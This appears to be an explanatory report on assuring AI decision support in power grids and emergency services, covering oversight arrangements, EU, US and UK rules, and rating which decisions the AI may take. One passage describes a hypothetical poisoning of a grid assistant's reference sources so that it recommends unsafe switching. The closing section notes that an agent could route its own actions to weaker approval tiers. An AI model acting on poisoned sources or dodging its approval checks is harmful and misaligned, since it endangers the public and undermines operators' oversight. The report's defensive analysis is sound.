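# Assuring AI-assisted decisions in critical national infrastructure: verification, override and decision records

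## AI-assisted decisions in infrastructure and what assurance means

Critical national infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, transport, communications and emergency services. Operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict faults, sort emergency calls and recommend what staff should do next. Sometimes the software also carries out the action. Assurance is justified confidence that an AI system does what its operator claims in actual use. That confidence has to rest on evidence that other people can check.

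Governments define critical infrastructure slightly differently. American law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate security, the economy, or public health and safety. *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides them into 16 sectors. The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities includes whatever is necessary for an essential service. The British definition, in *Contact Us* from the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), also includes the essential workers who operate the assets. On that definition, an AI that changes what control-room staff do has changed the infrastructure, even if it doesn't control any equipment directly.

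### Where the AI sits

Much of this infrastructure runs on operational technology, meaning computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Engineers often sort it into layers with the Purdue Model, which runs from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, matches AI uses to the layers roughly as follows.

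| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of an AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings that train or feed a predictive model |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | A lightweight model that spots anomalies on the controller itself |
| 2: local supervision | Control screens and the software behind them | A model that detects early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
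| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site, and databases of past readings | Recommendations to the staff who run the site |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and planning systems | A language model or agent that helps to organise work |

Most of the AI used at levels 0 to 3 is predictive models. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data copied from the control network. A recommendation written at level 4 still affects the valves and breakers at level 0 as soon as a person acts on it, so an assessor can learn from the level how the AI connects to the equipment, but little about how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suppliers also build AI into the devices they sell, as CISA warns, so an operator may own AI that it did not choose.

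Some of these tools are already used in control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes GridOptions as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage electricity network. It gives engineers several options, with evidence for and against each, rather than a single recommendation to accept or reject. For railways, the paper cites an automatic dispatching assistant at the German operator, while researchers are still testing more ambitious methods for rerouting trains in simulators. In air traffic, some planning tools work up to seven days ahead, which leaves people ample time to review the proposals.

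Emergency services fit the Purdue layers badly because they mostly control people and vehicles. In Colorado Springs, according to KOAA's *Colorado Springs Police Department launches AI system*, trained call takers still answer every 911 call while an AI transcribes and translates it and picks out critical details. Calls to the non-emergency line, more than half of the centre's total, go first to an AI agent, though callers can ask for a person. Figueroa, in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports a similar arrangement at the San Diego County sheriff's office, where an AI works out what non-emergency callers need and routes their calls, or puts them in the queue for a human dispatcher when it cannot tell. Both departments keep people on the emergency line, but the AI is still doing triage, because someone who calls the non-emergency number with a real emergency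 reaches the software first. Dispatch, the choice of which crew to send where, comes next, and in Colorado Springs it can now draw on an AI-written call summary.

Evacuation advice would need to draw on more information than a single call provides. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that merge live data from many agencies into one shared picture for emergency managers. Such agents could easily be extended to advise on which streets to clear, but that advice would be hard to reverse once people are on the road.

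It is unclear how common any of this is. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are only evaluating AI, so the share with AI in live use must be lower, perhaps much lower.

### The example operator

This report uses one example throughout, an invented electricity distributor whose AI makes 2,000 storm-response recommendations a year. Of these, 100 are to disconnect a feeder, a line that serves a district, and staff have 10 minutes to carry out each disconnection. All three numbers are also invented.

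Disconnections make up only 5% of the (invented) total, but they carry most of the danger. A broken line may lie live across a road until someone cuts the power, but disconnecting the wrong feeder cuts off a whole district, including the homes of people who depend on medical equipment. The workload is also uneven, averaging five or six recommendations a day but reaching dozens on a stormy night.

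### Three arrangements of person and machine

The example operator could connect its engineers and its AI in three ways:

1. Advice only. The AI recommends, and an engineer does the switching with the usual controls. The software has no route to the equipment.
2. Action on approval. The AI prepares the command, and the software sends it once an engineer agrees.
3. Supervised action. The AI sends the command itself while an engineer watches and may stop it.

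The arrangements differ in what happens if the engineer does nothing for ten minutes. The feeder stays on under advice only and action on approval, but under supervised action the district loses power. An assessor also has different things to check in each. For advice only, the main questions are whether the recommendation is good and how people use it. Action on approval adds two more questions, which are whether a command can ever go out without the engineer's agreement and whether the command sent is the one the engineer saw. For supervised action, the critical question is whether a person can notice a mistake and stop it before the breaker opens.

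People use "human in the loop" for advice, approval and supervision, which hides the differences between them. CISA recommends human-in-the-loop decision-making, but uses the term both when an AI only feeds recommendations into an existing change process and when systems rewrite control logic themselves, with thresholds at which a person can step in. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, reserve "in the loop" for approval and use "on the loop" for supervision. They treat this distinction as crucial because approval is part of the decision, whereas an override is added to it. A buyer who is promised "a human in the loop" still does not know whether a feeder will be on or off if nobody responds.

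Sharma and Pursiainen use these distinctions to argue for bounded autonomy, in which people set limits on what the AI may do and keep the decisions with the gravest consequences. They reason that a model trained on past data can handle the kind of variation in those data, but the worst events in infrastructure, such as a cascade of failures, often lie outside it. In a truly new situation, a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response, revert to a brittle routine or behave erratically. Because infrastructures depend on one another, a small failure can spread widely, often escalating through electricity and communications.

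People also perform worse in a crisis, because stress and overload narrow their attention and lower their tolerance for complexity. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore match the form of oversight to the function, and reject both full automation and reliance on a human override alone. Balancing load on a grid within milliseconds can run without people, inside fixed safety limits, because people are too slow to help. Steady running and predictive maintenance suit human supervision, while restoring or reconfiguring service needs human approval. In a large crisis, people take command by setting the goals, limits and escalation thresholds within which the AI must work. An operator may run several of these modes at once and switch between them.

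The paper's argument is conceptual, with no experiment to support it, and the switching looks like its weakest part. Someone has to notice when an ordinary storm has become an event absent from the model's training data, but the paper describes such events only in words and offers no measurement that would trigger the switch. The criteria still sort the example operator's work fairly well. Disconnecting a feeder is a reconfiguration with serious consequences, so it belongs under action on approval, and with a ten-minute limit nobody can argue that the decision must be made in milliseconds. Whether an engineer would actually use those minutes to think during a storm is a separate, empirical question.

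### The vocabulary of assurance

Suppose the example operator claims that its AI picks the right feeder to disconnect. Verification means checking the system against stated requirements, before use and repeatedly during it. The operator might run the AI on data from past storms and compare its choices with those of experienced engineers. A good score would be evidence that the AI chooses as those engineers would in past storms, which is a narrower claim than the operator's. An assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it, addresses this gap by stating the assumptions. These might include that next winter's network will resemble the one in the old data, or that the experienced engineers were right. Outsiders can then challenge the assumptions.

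Three more terms cover what happens when confidence fails. An override is the power of a person or a separate device to reject, change or stop an AI-assisted decision. A fallback is the non-AI way of doing the work once somebody has overridden the AI or switched it off. San Diego's queue for a human dispatcher is a simple example. A company can easily have an override without a fallback if it can stop the AI but employs nobody who can still manage the response to a storm by hand. The decision record is the stored account of one decision, with its inputs, system version, output, authority, human action and outcome. Without it, nobody can establish afterwards whether an engineer overrode the AI or whether the engineer was right to do so.

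In *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of AI in infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for the whole workflow. They call a workflow operationally trustworthy if it remains bounded, observable, auditable and recoverable under realistic conditions, which include failing sensors, incomplete information, deliberate manipulation and emergency time pressure. These conditions make the standard demanding, and a demonstration during routine operation with every sensor working tests none of them.

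Assurance overlaps with cybersecurity but is not the same. Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems, and CISA's guidance distinguishes it from safety, by which it always means physical safety. In a hypothetical scenario from Thapa and colleagues, a grid operator's AI assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets and supplier notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks procedurally normal. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts it. Here a security breach defeats the assurance, but an out-of-date network diagram could lead to the same outcome even in a secure system.

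Legal compliance is a separate question of whether the operator has met its duties, such as keeping documents or reporting incidents. Assurance and compliance can share evidence and difficulties. CISA points out, for example, that a regulator may require an audit trail of AI-driven decisions that the AI makes hard to produce. But an operator can have all its paperwork in order and know nothing about how the AI performs on its own feeders, or have excellent evidence of that performance and still miss a filing deadline.

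### Why one acceptance test is not enough

A utility that buys a pump or a protective relay (a device that trips a breaker when it detects a fault) tests it against its specification on delivery, and afterwards mostly checks for wear. This works because the design does not change, so the same current will produce the same response next year, and an engineer can trace why. AI systems break these conditions in several ways, some kinds of AI more than others. Nearly two months before the release of ChatGPT, Laplante and Kuhn (2022) had already proposed in *AI Assurance for the Public* to "trust but verify continuously", with assurance work that carries on after delivery.

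It can begin with drift, a change in the data, the equipment or the model that makes earlier test results a poor guide to present performance. Drift can occur even when the software stays the same. If households in one of the example operator's districts install solar panels and batteries, power starts to flow in patterns that are absent from the old storm data, and the acceptance test no longer reflects the current network.

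Suppliers also change the system. Thapa and colleagues count update channels as part of the AI supply chain, along with training data, model weights and cloud services. A supplier may replace a model for good reasons and leave the operator with a test report that covers only the previous version. Where many operators depend on the same supplier, a compromised or faulty update can reach all of them at once, whereas worn relays tend to fail one at a time.

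Engineers can infer less from a test result when they cannot inspect the system's reasoning. An engineer who understands a relay can predict how it will behave between the tested points. A neural network may choose the right feeder in every recorded storm for reasons that will not hold in the next one, and nobody can simply read those reasons from the model. Tools exist to explain a model's outputs, but CISA considers it an open question whether they are adequate for operational technology.

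Language models pose a further problem because their developers usually build in randomness, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Given identical storm data, a model might recommend disconnection on one run and waiting on the next. Passing an acceptance test once therefore doesn't show that the model would pass again, and the tester has to run each case many times and report how often the answer changes. Language models also make up plausible falsehoods. CISA concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. If disconnecting a feeder counts as a safety decision, as it seems to, the example operator might let a language model draft the explanation that the engineer reads, but not choose the feeder.

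Agents are harder still to test. An agent is software that takes a goal and chooses its own steps towards it, often using other programs. A test covers only the steps the agent chose on that run, and on another it may consult a different database or use its tools in a different order. There are too many possible sequences to test them all. Thapa and colleagues describe a way to reduce the testing needed, which they call bounded deployment: narrow permissions, controlled access to tools, isolation from other systems, a way to roll changes back, and human approval at set points. Testers can then check that these limits hold, even where they cannot check every sequence the limits allow. The example operator could let an agent read the network model and draft a switching plan, but give it no credential that would open a breaker.

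## Which laws and official guidance apply

The limits an operator must by law place on its AI depend mostly on where it operates, whether it supplies the AI or only uses it, what the AI is for, and when the system went into service. The European Union has a general AI statute that explicitly covers some infrastructure. In the United States and the United Kingdom, operators are mostly subject to older laws on safety, reliability and cybersecurity, and governments have also published a good deal of voluntary guidance on AI.

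A rule binds an operator if somebody has the power to penalise the operator for breaking it. Guidance is not binding on its own, but it can gain some force when a buyer copies it into a contract or a regulator uses it to judge whether an operator took reasonable care. An assessor should therefore ask who would enforce each claimed duty, and against whom.

### When the EU treats a system as high-risk

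The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A grid operator's duties therefore depend on whether its AI counts as a "safety component", a term the EU redefined in July 2026.

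Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a component can qualify as a safety component either because it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or because its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

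The supplier determines the intended purpose, so it has a reason to describe a switching tool as efficiency software. The failure test closes most of that loophole because it depends on what happens when the tool goes wrong. The example operator's AI seems to meet both tests, since its disconnections protect people from live lines and a wrong disconnection could endanger them. The same system also makes 1,900 (invented) other recommendations a year, which may have little to do with safety but don't take it out of the high-risk class.

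A supplier could still argue that an AI built into daily network operation is not a safety component. A recital in the original Act describes infrastructure safety components as systems that protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. The new failure test weakens that argument but does not entirely rule it out.

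Article 6(3) also exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The supplier must document its assessment that the system is exempt before sale and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. A tool that puts field reports into a standard format might qualify, but one that tells an engineer which feeder to disconnect within ten minutes would not.

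The test for emergency services is simpler because nobody has to show that the AI is a safety component. Point 5(d) of Annex III, as reproduced by SpringLex, covers AI intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", to dispatch crews, to set priorities for dispatch or to triage emergency patients. This includes software that ranks a call's urgency, but probably not software that only transcribes the call. The American arrangement in which an AI answers the non-emergency line would be a hard case in Europe, since its supplier could argue that it handles no emergency calls, even though it has to recognise those that arrive by mistake.

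Point 2 covers road traffic but not railways or aviation. Those sectors have their own product laws, listed in Section B of Annex I, and only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in products under those laws. The high-risk requirements apply through the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, with the matching safety requirements to apply by 2 August 2028. Railways and air traffic controllers should therefore start with their sector's law.

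### Provider or deployer

The Act splits duties between a "provider" and a "deployer". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A utility that buys its AI is normally a deployer, but one that builds AI for its own control room is both a provider and a deployer and has both sets of duties.

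Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider, even unintentionally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. If the example operator bought a language model for office work and then used it to choose feeders, it would legally become the provider of a high-risk system.

The original supplier would normally have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the amended article releases a supplier from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The operator could then have all of a provider's duties but no right under that article to the information it needs to meet them. It should read the supplier's terms before anyone in the control room tries the model.

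### Logs and oversight

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. A grid operator could therefore comply and still disagree with its supplier about whether the log should include the network diagram the AI used.

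Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for storm response, because an operator that kept logs only for that long could delete the log of a November storm in May, before anyone had compared it with the following winter. The operator would do better to base the period on the system's purpose and keep its logs for several storm seasons. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that many medium-sized firms have a retention policy but cannot prove that it covers the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

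Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but the article sets no test of whether they resist it.

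Article 26 requires deployers to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26*, an official summary, also lists duties to follow the instructions for use, manage input data, and inform affected workers and their representatives. IAPP warns that an organisational chart is poor evidence that a deployer has met these duties. It recommends showing a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the AI behaves abnormally. For the example operator, that would mean naming the engineer on each storm shift who can refuse a disconnection without first asking a manager.

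Article 26 also obliges a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk to suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authority, even if the deployer has followed the instructions. A utility that can't manage a storm without its AI cannot safely suspend the system during one. The Act does not use the word "fallback" for deployers, but it is hard to see how an operator could comply without one.

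Article 27 also requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. It exempts infrastructure safety components but not emergency dispatch. A fire service would have to consider, for example, whether its AI gives callers with strong accents a lower priority, while the electricity distributor would not need to do an equivalent assessment under this article.

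### Monitoring and incident reports

Under Article 72, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse evidence of how its system performs throughout the system's life. The European Commission must publish guidance on that plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties start.

The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to serious incidents. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. An incident counts whether the AI caused the harm directly or indirectly.

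The provider must report to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for most other serious incidents.

A provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it must notify the authority directly, according to VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

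If the example operator's AI wrongly disconnects a district and engineers restore the supply four hours later, the disruption may be serious but is hardly "irreversible", so the two-day limit probably does not apply. If a resident dies because a ventilator lost power, the ten-day limit applies. If nobody comes to serious harm, Article 73 may not require a report, even though the AI made the mistake that an assessor most needs to know about. The operator should therefore keep its own record of such cases.

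Cybersecurity law sets separate, shorter deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU's NIS2 directive requires essential operators to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Article 73 of the AI Act exempts some providers of Annex III systems from most AI incident reports if other EU law already imposes equivalent duties. An operator that builds its own AI should settle in advance with its authority whether NIS2 duties count as equivalent, because engineers will have no time to discuss it after an outage.

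### Who checks, and against what standard

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. For infrastructure safety components and emergency dispatch, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Biometrics is currently the only Annex III area in which outside assessors, called notified bodies, have a role. A CE marking on the example operator's storm-response software would therefore normally mean that the provider had assessed the software itself. A buyer that wanted an independent check would have to require it in the contract.

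National authorities supervise infrastructure AI once it is in use. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but it exempts the critical infrastructure systems in Annex III point 2. It has no such general exemption for emergency-call systems. If one company built both a language model and a call-triage product based on it, the AI Office would supervise that company, while a national authority would usually supervise the ambulance service that used the product.

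Suppliers also lack finished standards to check themselves against. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a product that meets the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, 18229-1, that covers logging, transparency and human oversight. In July 2026 the EU cited late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Even finished standards may fit control rooms badly. CISA observes that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than operational technology.

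### The dates, and systems already in use

The duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which includes infrastructure safety components and emergency dispatch. For AI in products under Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus postponed both dates, the first from August 2026. It did not explicitly postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk start on the same later dates. In practice, the duties in Articles 72 and 73 should therefore begin at the same time as the others.

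One duty already applies to providers and deployers, who since February 2025 have had to attend to their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. The July 2026 amendment softened this to a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, and it states that employers do not have to guarantee any individual's level.

The largest exception is for older systems. If a system enters service before its start date for the high-risk duties, they apply only once its design changes significantly. The European Union uses the date the first unit of a type and model entered service, so a utility could buy another unit in 2029 and still be exempt, as long as the design had not changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

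A private distributor that switches on its AI in November 2027 could thus remain outside these duties indefinitely, while one that waits until January 2028 must meet them all. An operator might keep an old model to avoid the duties. It is unclear how large an update must be to count as a significant design change, and suppliers update AI often. Anyone assessing an operator should therefore ask for the date the AI was first put into service and a full list of changes since then.

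### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA published joint guidance on AI in operational technology with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies on 3 December 2025. It sets out four principles and is the most specific official advice for control rooms in any of the agencies' countries.

The first is to understand AI, including its failures and its effects on staff. CISA suggests teams learn to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or their own senses. The second is to consider whether AI suits the job, since an established tool may already do it. Operators that go ahead should require suppliers to disclose embedded AI, say where the models run, and warn customers if the suppliers find signs that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should control when to disable AI features. Data should preferably flow out of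 the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent route back in.

The third principle is to set up governance and assurance, with clear roles, regular audits, and testing away from live equipment before any testing on it. CISA also advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example if the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. This is probably the most useful advice in the guidance, because operators have to decide what counts as failure before they depend on the system. But CISA does not suggest any values for these thresholds. Its fictional worked example, an AI that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, includes a target of 25% less downtime but no error rate at which staff should switch the AI off.

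The fourth principle is to embed oversight and failsafes. Operators should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, log inputs and outputs, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI when it fails. Logs should identify the AI separately from any ordinary user or machine. If the example operator's software sent an approved command under the engineer's login, an investigator could not tell from the log whether a person or the software opened the breaker.

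The guidance advises against using "AI such as LLMs" for safety decisions, a phrase that covers more than language models. This advice appears in a table of risks rather than among the four principles, so a reader who skims the headings will miss it. The guidance also warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. An operator could hardly cite it in support of an AI that disconnects feeders by itself.

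All of the CISA guidance is voluntary. CISA states that it imposes no requirements and does not override existing legal duties. An operator may adopt only parts of it, so a claim to "follow the CISA guidance" means little unless the operator says which parts.

### The United States

The most demanding federal rules on AI are those for federal agencies, set out in Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. The memorandum defines a use of AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as safety or critical infrastructure. It presumes that AI uses in safety-critical functions of infrastructure, including electrical grids and emergency services, are high-impact. Human review of the output does not by itself change that classification.

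For each high-impact use, an agency must:

1. test the AI before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment;
3. monitor performance and harmful effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight, with a failsafe where appropriate;
6. offer affected people a remedy or appeal;
7. seek feedback from users and the public.

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to implement and document these practices, and required them to stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers, review them every year and report them to OMB. A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, adds conditions for buying language models but does not replace these practices.

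None of this binds a private electricity distributor. If the example operator were an investor-owned utility in a US state, it would answer mainly to that state's utility commission. Federal reliability standards apply to the high-voltage grid, but federal law excludes local distribution from them, so they might not cover the operator's feeders. M-25-21 would apply if a federal agency ran the same AI on its own network. The private operator could still adopt OMB's seven practices as a reasonable checklist, but OMB would not inspect the results.

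The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may offer a more suitable checklist. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary method for managing AI risks, and *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note of 7 April, proposes a version for infrastructure operators. The profile is intended to cover deterministic behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation, and graceful degradation, in which a system loses functions in stages instead of all at once. It would also help operators turn these into requirements for suppliers. Its examples include diagnostic assistants that give auditable reasons for each recommendation, and plant monitors that watch for conditions outside those in which engineers verified them.

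For now this is a list of intentions. NIST's *Concept Note*, the page that announced the project, invites operators and suppliers to join a community of interest and comment, but NIST appears not to have published a draft profile as of early October 2026. In September, NIST released a draft of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), which covers the security of control systems in general and is open for comment until 30 November. None of the main changes that NIST lists for the guide concerns AI.

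The White House has also issued an executive order on AI. *AI Has Changed the Critical Infrastructure Threat Equation* (Orton, 2026), a trade article from August, discusses how the order could reshape cybersecurity, funding and security standards for essential services. An executive order directs federal agencies, so a private utility would normally be affected only through a later rule, grant condition or contract. In California, recommendations are due on 18 November 2026. These will be proposals, which an operator should list as duties only if lawmakers or a regulator adopt them.

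### The United Kingdom

Britain has no general AI statute, so sector regulators apply existing law. An electricity distributor must meet its licence conditions, electrical safety rules, and the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services to manage risks to the systems they depend on. These duties apply to the operator whether an error comes from a person, a relay or an AI.

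Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. The guidance covers governance, risk management and staff competence, and is meant to keep the use of AI safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. It adds no new obligations, so an energy company may depart from it, but it would be wise to record why, because Ofgem also enforces the company's licence. CISA refers operators to the British government's voluntary code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI.

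If the example operator were in Britain, it could therefore break the law if its AI cut off the wrong district, even if it had no AI-specific duty. A British supplier that sold the same system in the EU would come under the AI Act, which applies to providers wherever they are based.

The table lists the AI-specific duties and advice for the three jurisdictions. "High-risk dates" means 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

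| Duty or advice | Who bears it | Binding? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | EU providers and deployers | Yes | February 2025, softened July 2026 |
| Design in logging and human oversight | EU provider | Yes | High-risk dates |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Whichever EU party controls them | Yes | High-risk dates |
| Assign competent overseers, monitor, suspend if risky | EU deployer | Yes | High-risk dates |
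| Monitor after sale and report serious incidents | EU provider, alerted by deployer | Yes | In practice, high-risk dates |
| Bring older public-authority systems into line | EU provider and deployer | Yes | By 2 August 2030 |
| Seven practices in M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Yes, unless waived | 3 April 2026 |
| Joint guidance from CISA, ASD and partners | Infrastructure operators | No | 3 December 2025 |
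| NIST infrastructure profile | US operators and suppliers | No, still in preparation | No date |
| California recommendations | Nobody yet | No, proposals | Due 18 November 2026 |
| Ofgem guidance | Energy companies in Great Britain | No | May 2025 |

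## Choosing which decisions the AI may take and testing it before use

An operator must settle what an AI is for before testing it, and should do so separately for each decision the AI might take. An inventory of systems would list the example operator's storm-response software once, with one risk rating. That rating would be either too lax for cutting off a district or needlessly strict for telling a crew which fault to visit next.

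### Rating the decisions

Each entry on the list should describe what will change if somebody acts on the output, such as "open the breaker on this feeder". "Optimise the network" is too vague to rate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can anticipate the hazards of a specific function, whereas the hazards of a general-purpose system depend on everything people might ask of it. A utility that lists "control-room assistant" as one item therefore has to consider everything staff might ask the assistant, even if they only ever use it for three things.

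The operator then rates each decision on four points:

1. Worst consequence. Engineers often use a method called HAZOP, which asks what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. "Absent" is easy to forget with AI, but a disconnection that the software never recommends leaves a live line across a road.
2. Reversibility. This should describe the harm rather than the switch. An engineer can close a breaker again in seconds, but cannot undo a death that happened while it was open.
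3. Time available. If checking a recommendation takes 12 minutes and staff have 10, their approval is a formality. *The Black Box Problem* (2025), a preprint without peer review, gives the example of a nuclear reactor operator who has no time to double-check the sensor readings behind a recommendation.
4. Whether a person could detect an error. This depends on what the person can see that did not come from the AI.

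Detection is probably the easiest of these to overrate, because people can have the right evidence and not use it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1989 Kegworth air crash, which killed 47 people. A fan blade broke in one engine of a Boeing 737, and the pilots shut down the other. Several instruments correctly showed which engine was faulty, but there was smoke in the cabin, and in the earlier 737s that the pilots knew, smoke would have pointed to the engine they shut down. A correct voltage reading on a control room screen is therefore weak evidence that an engineer would catch a wrong recommendation during a storm.

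The ratings lead to one of the three arrangements of person and machine, or to a fourth option, which is to keep the AI out:

- No AI, if a wrong answer could kill and nobody could detect it in time.
- Action on approval, if the consequences are serious, a person can check the answer, and the time saved by letting the software send the command matters.
- Advice only, if there is so much time that connecting the software to the equipment would gain nothing.
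- Supervised action, if the harm is small and staff can undo it, or if people are too slow to help and fixed limits keep the harm small.

The table applies these rules to four of the example operator's decisions. All the ratings are invented.

| Decision | Worst consequence | Can staff undo the harm? | Time available | Could a person detect an error? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where crews wait before a storm | Slower repairs | Mostly, by moving crews | A day | Yes, from the forecast and past storms | Advice only |
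| Disconnect a feeder | Death, from a live line or from loss of power to medical equipment | No | 10 minutes | Usually, from field reports and voltage readings | Action on approval |
| Reorder visits to minor faults | Some customers wait longer | Yes | Several minutes | Yes, the dispatcher sees the queue | Supervised action |
| Reconnect a feeder after repairs | Electrocution of a repair worker | No | Hours if necessary | Not from the control room | No AI |

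Reconnection gets a stricter rating than disconnection because only the crew knows whether anyone is still touching the line, and that information may not appear in any data the AI receives. The operator also loses little by waiting for the crew to confirm that everyone is clear. A tool that could only object to a reconnection would be a separate entry on the list. Its advice might be useful, provided that staff never treated the lack of an objection as permission. If the storm-response software were a language model, disconnection would be rated "no AI" as well, because official advice is against using such models for safety decisions.

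### Approval tiers in a cybersecurity design

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents that help financial firms investigate attacks. The scheme has three tiers. In Tier 1, the agent does reversible work, such as looking up a suspicious address, without approval. In Tier 2, an analyst must countersign medium-impact steps, such as containment that staff can reverse or a draft notice to a regulator. In Tier 3, a named person must explicitly approve actions that are severe, hard to reverse or affect customers, and record a justification.

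In the paper's worked example, an agent finds an email requesting a transfer of €184,000, probably from someone impersonating a client. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, which puts the case in Tier 2, so the workflow stops until an analyst countersigns.

Disconnecting a feeder would belong in Tier 3. The recorded justification is worth copying because having to give a reason makes an engineer look for one. With ten minutes available, though, the form would have to be very short.

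The routing is harder to recommend. In the system Fatouros and colleagues describe, the main agent sorts actions into tiers by type, severity, confidence and reversibility, so an overconfident agent could place its own action in a tier with less scrutiny. The sorting also leaves out the time available, and there is no tier for decisions the AI should have no part in. The example operator would do better to set the arrangement for each decision in advance, in ordinary software that the AI cannot alter. That software could add scrutiny when confidence is low, without ever removing it when confidence is high.

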